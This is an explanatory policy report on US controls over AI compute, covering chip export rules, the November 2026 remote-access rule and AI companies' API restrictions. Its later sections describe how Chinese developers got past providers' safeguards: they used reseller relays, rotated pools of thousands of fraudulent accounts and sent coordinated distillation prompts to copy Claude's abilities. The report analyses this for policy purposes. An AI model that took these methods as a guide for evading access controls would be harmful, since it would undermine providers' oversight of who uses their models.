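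Pressure on a government can improve inspectors' access. In October 2022 BIS changed its rules on the Unverified List, which names companies that it could not confirm as reliable. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) explains that BIS could now move a listed company to the Entity List if the company's government persistently failed to cooperate with checks, so Beijing's refusals would hurt Chinese companies directly. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 in the fiscal year that began that month. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) gives a lower figure for China over a longer period, probably because it leaves out Hong Kong. The timing suggests that the threat worked, though the number of checks fell again in 2024. But the extra visits did not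 make it any easier to see how an AI chip was being used. The third premise of the 2022 argument therefore holds up well, even if inspections are less hopeless than they were in 1998.

### How banks report suspicion

Banks face a similar problem, since a payment for a stolen car looks much like a payment for a legally sold one. American law requires banks to monitor transactions continuously. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, or when it can find no lawful explanation for the transaction. It usually has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer. Investigators can search the report along with millions of others, but it does not accuse anyone of a crime.

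FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, more than 12,000 a day. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017, most of them generated by software, and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. If those rates held everywhere, 1,000 alerts would lead to 40 reports, and law enforcement would follow up on one or two of them.

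The banks that took part would like lighter rules, and the 4 percent leaves out investigators who use a report without contacting the bank. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report and estimated that 72 percent had used the banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most reports lead nowhere but an investigator who already has a suspect may find an old one valuable.

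Banks also have a reason to report too much, because regulators punish them for missing a crime but seldom for filing an unnecessary report. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after criminals had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through it. Its automated system had failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by value for more than six years.

A chip seller could not copy this system, because after delivery it sees nothing comparable to a transaction. A data center operator that rents out chips can see more, such as how many a customer uses and for how long. A company that serves its own AI model can see the requests, so it can look for misuse directly. Banks can also learn what money laundering looks like from decades of convictions, but there are hardly any confirmed cases of a civilian customer secretly training a military model. Detection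 software would therefore have few examples to be trained on, and most of its alerts would concern innocent customers.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026, a month after President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly reversed the 2022 decision. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced the presumption that licenses for chip exports to China would be denied with a case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Exporters must meet conditions on both the sale and the use.

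| Condition | Evidence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform no better than the exporter says | Tests on a sample from each shipment | An independent laboratory in the United States |
| China's total is at most half of what US customers have received, measured in computing power | Sales records for that product | BIS |
| American customers face no delay, and the sale takes no manufacturing capacity from them | Supply data | BIS, though it has to judge what would have happened otherwise |
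| No military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no barred users | Statements from the exporter and buyer | Mostly the buyer in China |
| No remote access for barred parties | The buyer's KYC procedures | Mostly the buyer in China |
| No transfer to undisclosed users of model weights trained on rented chips, unless BIS agrees | The buyer's commitment | Mostly the buyer in China |

The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places, and describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The rule says BIS will routinely verify what exporters certify.

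The volume cap works even if every buyer lies. If American customers had received a million H200s since the chip went on sale, Chinese customers could have up to 500,000, including any that reached the Chinese military. The cap limits the total for good and bad uses alike, and BIS can check it without going to China. Laboratory tests also prevent Nvidia or AMD from quietly shipping a faster chip, but they don't show what the buyer does with a permitted one.

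For the conditions on use, BIS relies on the Chinese buyer much as it relied on exporters in the 1990s. The condition on model weights improves on the older rules because it accounts for the possibility that a company could keep every chip in its own building and still give a military customer the weights produced on them. But BIS has no obvious way to detect when someone copies the weights.

The rule is also more lenient where American officers have less access. Tencent can get a case-by-case review if it applies for H200s for a data center in Shenzhen, but BIS still presumes that it will deny a license for the same chips in an Indonesian data center. American officers can inspect the Indonesian site for up to five years without asking Beijing.

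Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing that month that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). BIS argued that the conditions protected national security while preserving American leadership in AI. The two sides disagree partly about the second premise of the 2022 argument, that civilian and military work in China are inseparable. KYC checks by a Chinese company can't keep the two apart if that premise is true, but a ban on all sales needlessly blocked many customers if it is false.

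### What BIS approved and what arrived

BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, which EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, including their subsidiaries, could each buy 150,000 chips. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

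The committee pointed out that the Department of War had designated some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. A company can meet the legal definition for that designation without being a military end user under the EAR, so this does not prove that BIS broke its own rule. But one department classed Alibaba as a military company while another approved it as a civilian customer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals, which would have left them less time to look into such questions.

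In late February, the top US export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American chips. In August it let in the first deliveries but required buyers to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

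Nvidia said on November 17 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, and that it was no longer shipping any. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under American law the chips there have already reached their destination.

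China's import limits have therefore held down deliveries more than the American volume cap has. They have also left the American conditions on use largely untested. If the 180-day limit applies, BIS officers have until about February 2027 to visit the first H200s, which arrived in August, and until April to visit the last ones that Nvidia sold in October. No results of such visits are public so far. Even a favorable result would show only that the chips were in the buyer's data center on the day of the visit.

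## Rented computing: the US remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot get advanced AI chips at home can rent them abroad. For years American export rules hardly restricted such rentals. The remote access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a license for the larger ones, and different parts of the rule rely on location, ownership and end use.

### Why renting escaped rules about shipments

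Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s, installs them in Johor, Malaysia, and rents them to a company in Hangzhou. Engineers in Hangzhou log in over the internet, upload their data, train a model and download the weights. The only shipment is the one to Johor, which needed no license before November 2026. The Chinese company buys a service, which BIS did not treat as subject to the EAR.

The ownership test for AI chips did not cover rented computing, because it too applied only to shipments. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 reaffirmed that sending advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China requires a license wherever the chips go. The company in Hangzhou therefore needed a license to put its own H100s in Johor, but not to rent H100s from the data center next door. The difference hardly matters for training a model,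 since a developer can do that on rented chips.

The line between buying and renting was not always clear. If a Malaysian company orders servers that a single Chinese tenant has chosen and will fully occupy, an official could argue that the tenant was the real recipient. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, warns that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" by BIS about the legal status of earlier deployments. Operators who thought they were using a lawful gap may find that BIS disagrees. The May guidance at least let data centers keep using, until further notice, chips they might have received without a required license.

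Renting leaves the supplier with more control than selling, because a data center can cut off a tenant and has records of how many chips the tenant used and when. Some people therefore saw renting as the safer way to do business with Chinese companies. But a tenant can download the model weights as soon as the training run ends, and the supplier can't get them back by cutting off the tenant afterward.

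### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with 60 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers later took the trained model's weights back to China. The employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then switched to a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

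In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indonesia. The telecommunications company Indosat had bought them for about $100 million, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was to use them. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with American export rules. The seller was an American company partly owned by Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

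Another case involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that American officials suspect Megaspeed of selling remote access to Chinese companies, among other things. If the Times report is right, YTL had a Malaysian tenant with a Singaporean parent, and the company using the chips was in neither country.

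These accounts come from journalists, not courts. They also don't show how much computing Chinese companies rent in total, because there is no public register of rentals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asia, so the practice was not limited to small startups.

### The Remote Access Security Act

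Congress has considered closing the gap by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It lapses if the Senate has not passed it when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The disputed point is what counts as a cloud service. The bill covers use of a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud computing service, and companies use that term for very different products. One customer rents bare servers and can train anything on them, another uses an accounting program that runs on someone else's servers, and a third sends questions to a finished AI model. All three are in some sense using a chip remotely, so on a broad reading BIS could require a license for a Chinese student's chatbot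 subscription. A narrow reading limited to bare servers would leave out a service that trains a model to order and hands over the weights. Supporters of broad wording can answer that the bill only gives BIS a power, which BIS would then have to use sensibly. Cloud companies have more reason to worry, since they would have to comply with whatever BIS decided.

BIS avoided the problem in its own rule by continuing to regulate the chips. The rule makes shipments and later transfers of chips depend on whom the data center serves, but it does not declare renting to be an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* therefore describes the old position on cloud computing as narrowed but not entirely overturned.

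### How the rule works

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country and covers computing provided indirectly, for instance through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

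BIS classes the rule as an end-use control because it depends on what the data center does with the chips. But the activity that needs a license is serving customers with a certain headquarters or parent company, so in substance it is an ownership test.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several of them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator serving a Chinese customer with 700 H100s in Johor and another 700 in Indonesia would be under the limit at each site. If the sites are linked, the total is about 22 million TPP and the operator needs a license.

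The obligation continues after delivery. If a data center buys chips for a Malaysian bank and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* rule, which takes many foreign-made products out of the EAR if only a small part of their value is American, so a server built abroad around a covered American chip remains covered.

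Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily fine a company in Johor that has no business in the United States, but it can stop that company from buying the next generation of chips.

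The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems. This is the one place where a customer's purpose decides the outcome.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only this provision, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without the country license but still needs a license if it will rent too many of them to a Chinese customer.

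| Part of the rule | Basis | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| License to supply a data center that serves companies from D:5 countries or Macau above the threshold | Ownership | The chips' supplier |
| License when a data center later starts serving them | Ownership | The owner, operator or other party making the change |
| Exemption for recommenders | End use | Whoever relies on it, usually with evidence from the customer |
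| License for chips going to the five countries | Location | The chips' supplier |
| Exception for American companies | Ownership | The chips' supplier, which must report |

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip made for certain foreign designers is not meant for data centers, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

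### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 40,000 each and come in racks of 72, so a rack has about 2.88 million and a little over four racks reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would have more than seven times the threshold. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s, a common arrangement.

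TPP can also be converted into the amount of training a tenant could do. Dividing by the bit length gives the number of operations per second, and developers often train with 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, which gives

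7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

With 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of the work, the total could be up to twice as high.

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025. A tenant at the threshold would need more than 50 years to perform that many operations. The leading training runs of late 2026 were probably larger, though companies seldom publish these figures for their newest models.

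Important work can still fit under the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. The run used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. A tenant could also use those chips to run a finished model for many customers or adapt one to a particular task.

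BIS has set the threshold well below what a company needs to compete with the leading developers, but high enough that most universities and small businesses fall below it. A lower threshold would require checks on thousands of minor customers, while a higher one would let a customer do more training before anyone had to check who owned that customer. Because the threshold is fixed, it will cover clusters with fewer chips as chips improve. Reaching it takes 760 H100s or about 300 Blackwells, and may take fewer than 100 chips of a later generation.

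### The Singapore customer under the rule

Suppose that the invented Singaporean company with a parent in Beijing rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator.

Sending the chips to Malaysia needs a license of its own. Whether the rental creates a further requirement depends on the customer:

| The customer's situation | Computing rented | License needed because of the rental? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in Beijing, trains a shopping recommender | 15.8 million TPP | No, because of the exemption |
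| Parent in Beijing, trains a general language model | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| Parent in Beijing, trains a language model on 700 chips | 11.1 million TPP | No, if the operator serves no other such customers |
| Sold to a Singaporean investor, trains a language model | 15.8 million TPP | No |

The first two situations can involve the same company on consecutive days. If its engineers finish the recommender on Monday and start a language model on Tuesday, the operator needs a license before Tuesday, even though the contract, the chips and the shareholders are the same. The operator must either rely on the customer to report the change or have a way to detect it.

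The condition in the third row is there because it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing for "an entity" from a listed country and in another to computing for "companies". An operator with ten Chinese customers who each rent 100 H100s is far below the threshold if customers are counted separately, but above it if they are counted together. A careful operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise.

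### Splitting, hidden customers and recommenders

A customer can stay under the threshold by renting from several unrelated suppliers, each of which sees only its own share. The provision on linked data centers seems aimed mainly at a single operator's sites. It is less clear whether the provision would apply when a customer connects two suppliers' data centers. Either supplier might not know about the connection.

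Technical constraints and cost limit how far a company can split its computing among suppliers. Chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. A company would also need at least 66 suppliers to assemble 50,000 H100s in lots below the threshold. Researchers are reducing the need for fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often, although the experiments used small models. Some work already needs little communication between chips, so a developer can test ideas, produce artificial training data or serve finished models on many separate clusters. Splitting therefore does more to undermine a limit on a company's total computing than a limit on its largest single training run. BIS could respond by collecting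 and comparing suppliers' reports, but a supplier that thinks it is under the threshold may have nothing to report.

Hidden parents are a greater difficulty, because the license requirement depends on identifying them. Suppliers and data centers have to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. In the reported Alibaba case, the tenant was Speedmatrix and Alibaba was its customer, so even a complete record of Speedmatrix's owners might not have led to Alibaba. A data center therefore has to trace its tenant's customers as well as its tenant's owners, but a reseller may regard its customer list as its most valuable secret.

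The company with three Malaysian directors in the hard-drive case shows how little corporate papers may reveal. But a data center operator learns more about its customers than a company that sells chips once. The operator sees who asks for technical help, where payments and network connections come from, and whether a tenant with no evident business is using millions of dollars' worth of computing every month. Ignoring such signs is risky because the EAR define knowledge broadly. The operator can also act on them more easily than a seller could, because the chips are still in its building.

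Proving that a workload is a recommender may be the hardest part. The customer can describe its system and promise not to train anything else. The operator can compare this with what it observes, such as how many chips work together and how much data they exchange. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies can learn a good deal from such measurements without reading their customers' data. An operator can feasibly tell a large training job from a group of small ones, but it is harder to tell what the job is for, and recommenders have come to look more like language models. In 2024 researchers at Meta described recommenders of up to 1.5 trillion parameters, with an architecture closely related to that of language models but using users' clicks and purchases in place of words.

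The companies most likely to claim the exemption include some that the rule is mainly meant to restrain. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommenders and also develops general AI models. If it rents 10,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations and uses 1,000 of them at night for a language model, the operator would have to detect the language model work in a cluster that is nearly always busy. The exemption spares a large amount of harmless business, but it depends on the same kind of evidence that American officials could not get when they inspected computers in the 1990s. An operator can get that evidence more easily than a visiting official because it has access to its own machines, but it may not want to look, since it earns rent from the customer.

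A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia also appears to be outside the new control. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its concern as computing in "foreign data centers". American authorities can at least question an operator in Virginia and demand its records without asking another government.

### Reactions

Supporters see the rule as overdue. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". The argument for the rule is mostly about consistency. If a Chinese company needs a license to own 10,000 chips in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the same company use them without one. But the rule still treats renting more leniently than owning.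 BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case, whereas it presumes that it will deny a Chinese company a license to put its own chips in Malaysia. This difference may be deliberate, because a company that rents out chips can be told to stop.

Industry lawyers have focused on what their clients must do. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for customers from D:5 countries separate, and that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. This advice is sound for clients and also indicates where the rule will come under pressure.

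Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government had asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the position of data centers that serve third parties, which bears directly on the reseller problem. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) says that the ministry plans to notify all 117 approved data center projects once it has official word from Washington. The ministry has also told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six related companies that BIS listed with it.

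A few days before the rule came out, the Malaysian government was considering going further with a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could help enforcement more than another American regulation would, because Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor when Malaysian law permits. The American threat of trade penalties gives the government a reason to pass the law, but it has also invested in the industry and may not want the law to be too strict.

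Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that Southeast Asian operators had contracted might never be built. This is one anonymous person's guess, and operators had reserved that capacity partly in the hope of Chinese demand that might not have come even without the rule. Data centers that serve social media and online shops may suffer less because of the recommender exemption. The slowdown also began before the rule. On November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quoted bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped. Lenders were already worried about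 the smuggling investigations and expected new controls.

Singapore's government was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). American officials had reason to take the warning seriously, because China had followed a similar complaint with controls on rare earths after the Affiliates Rule.

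Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement reads almost like a disclaimer. BIS still has to interpret the rule, decide license applications and answer operators' questions, and its staff know the chip regulations best. However, BIS had left the gap open since 2009, so officials elsewhere could reasonably think it needed pressure to act.

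The government also issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Advance notice would have given Chinese customers and their suppliers months to bring in chips and sign contracts before the rule applied. But it might also have clarified whether small customers count together and how an operator can show that a system is a recommender. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers with existing Chinese customers need their licenses just four weeks after that, so they will probably have to apply before BIS responds to the comments.

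## Access to models through an API: what AI companies enforce

The US government has mostly let the companies that run AI models decide who can use them through an API. The companies' terms of service set restrictions based on a combination of location, ownership and end use.

### What a provider can see

When a customer opens an account, the provider sees an email address, a payment method and an IP address, which usually indicates the country of the internet connection. The provider may also ask for documents. Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can see the content, number and timing of requests, and which software sends them.

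| Signal | Basis it helps to apply | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Location | The traffic passes through a computer in another country |
| Payment method | Location | Somebody else is paying |
| Identity card or company registration number | Location and ownership | The person or company is acting for another |
| Content of the requests | End use | The same request can serve a good or a bad purpose |
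| Matching behavior across many accounts | Ownership and end use | One organization's requests are mixed with other people's |

Location signals are easy to collect, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them strictly. According to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country. Travelers who connect from such a country may wrongly keep getting an error message after they return home, but this is a minor problem, and OpenAI suggests that they clear their browser's cookies.

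A provider knows less about customers who reach its model through another company, such as a cloud platform that holds their names and payment details. Some business customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, which means the provider does not keep their requests. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models in either situation because it knows less about who is asking and why.

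### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of countries where customers may use their models through an API. None of the lists includes China. The companies do not simply copy the government's lists. OpenAI, for example, supports Afghanistan, which is in Country Group D:5. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use its services outside the listed countries or offer access there, which covers resellers. Anthropic's commercial terms also bind a customer's own users, so a Singaporean company that builds an app on Anthropic's Claude models may not serve it to people in Shanghai.

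The three companies also forbid largely the same uses, including terrorism, malicious hacking and training competing models. The ban on training competing models matters for the campaigns described below because a developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers breaks an end-use restriction wherever it is.

Identity checks are newer. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations seeking API access to some of its most advanced models to verify themselves with a government ID. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users a year later. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted the company as saying that it did so in a "small number of cases".

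AI companies check users' identities before allowing some uses because they can't judge purpose from the request. A request to find the flaws in a program may come from the company that wrote it or from a thief, and a model given only the request must help both or refuse both. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program vets people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's safeguards refuse fewer requests from approved users but still restrict those that could enable real-world harm. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access, and reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic has been more cautious and has not released its Mythos models to the general public.

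Vetted access still relies on a proxy for end use. A hospital's security team is unlikely to attack other hospitals, but OpenAI infers this from the team's employer and record without knowing what the team will do.

### Anthropic's ownership ban

Until September 2025, Anthropic's regional limits depended on where customers were located. Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere, and many had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the limits to organizations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. These include any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered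 in such regions. The limits also apply to customers who use Claude through cloud services.

Anthropic's main reason was the Chinese government's legal power over parent companies. It also feared that subsidiaries would build applications that ended up serving foreign militaries, or would use Claude's answers to train rival models.

If the invented Singaporean shopping company became a joint venture with half its shares held in Beijing and half in Singapore, Anthropic's percentage test would not cover it, because it would not be "more than 50%" Chinese-owned. The Treasury's rule applies at exactly 50 percent, so it would cover the company if the Beijing owner were a blocked person. Anthropic's test also applies to shares held by companies, not people, so it would not cover a firm owned directly by five individuals in Beijing. Anthropic could still refuse either customer under its broader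 language about control, but it would then have to judge influence instead of counting shares.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first of its kind by a US AI company and reported that an Anthropic executive put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue. Anthropic's sales were then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the loss was perhaps 2 to 6 percent. The executive also conceded that some of the business would go to competitors. A ban by one provider has little effect on customers who can easily switch to another. Chinese companies also had capable models of their own, so The Decoder doubted that the ban would have much practical effect in China at first.

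Anthropic also has to find out who owns its customers. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks businesses for their legal name, address and registration number, and for the ID of the person applying. As with Megaspeed, these details may not reveal whom the shareholders are acting for.

### Resold access

A customer who can't pass these checks can buy access from someone who has. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and elsewhere, and take payment in yuan. They forward each request through accounts registered abroad, so the provider sees a foreign account and a foreign connection.

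Most of the buyers are ordinary users rather than spies or rival laboratories. They include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare, and some pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little because they collect free credits meant for new users, share one subscription among several customers, and sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers. Some cheat customers by charging for an advanced model and sending the request to a cheaper one.

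Those discounts mean that a student in Beijing may pay less for Claude than a student in Boston, whereas Chinese buyers paid markups for smuggled chips. Because of the country block, the Beijing student can't be sure which model is answering or who is storing the conversation, but that will hardly stop a buyer who mainly wants a lot of output.

Tighter checks have not obviously reduced the resale of access. Research by Zilan Qian, cited by Tom's Hardware, suggests that each new control by Anthropic created a market for evading it and that unauthorized access did not fall overall. The second finding is less certain because nobody outside the resale business knows how much access it sells.

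Resellers also hide who owns the organizations using a model. In 2026, Anthropic investigated an account and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses at a state-linked laboratory. Checking who owned the account would have identified only the reseller.

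### The first account of distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts, saves its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use distillation to acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights or paying for the research that went into it.

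In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. They gained access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

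On average, each account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

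Finding a campaign is easier than proving who ran it. Anthropic says it identified the companies responsible with "high confidence", based on network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These are good kinds of evidence, but Anthropic described the data without publishing it, so outsiders can't check who was responsible.

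### What came out later in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
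| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of it. Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, so the true growth could be smaller. Even so, the largest campaign it had measured took place after the ownership ban, the February disclosure and Anthropic's tightening of verification for the education, research and startup accounts that resellers most often exploited. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

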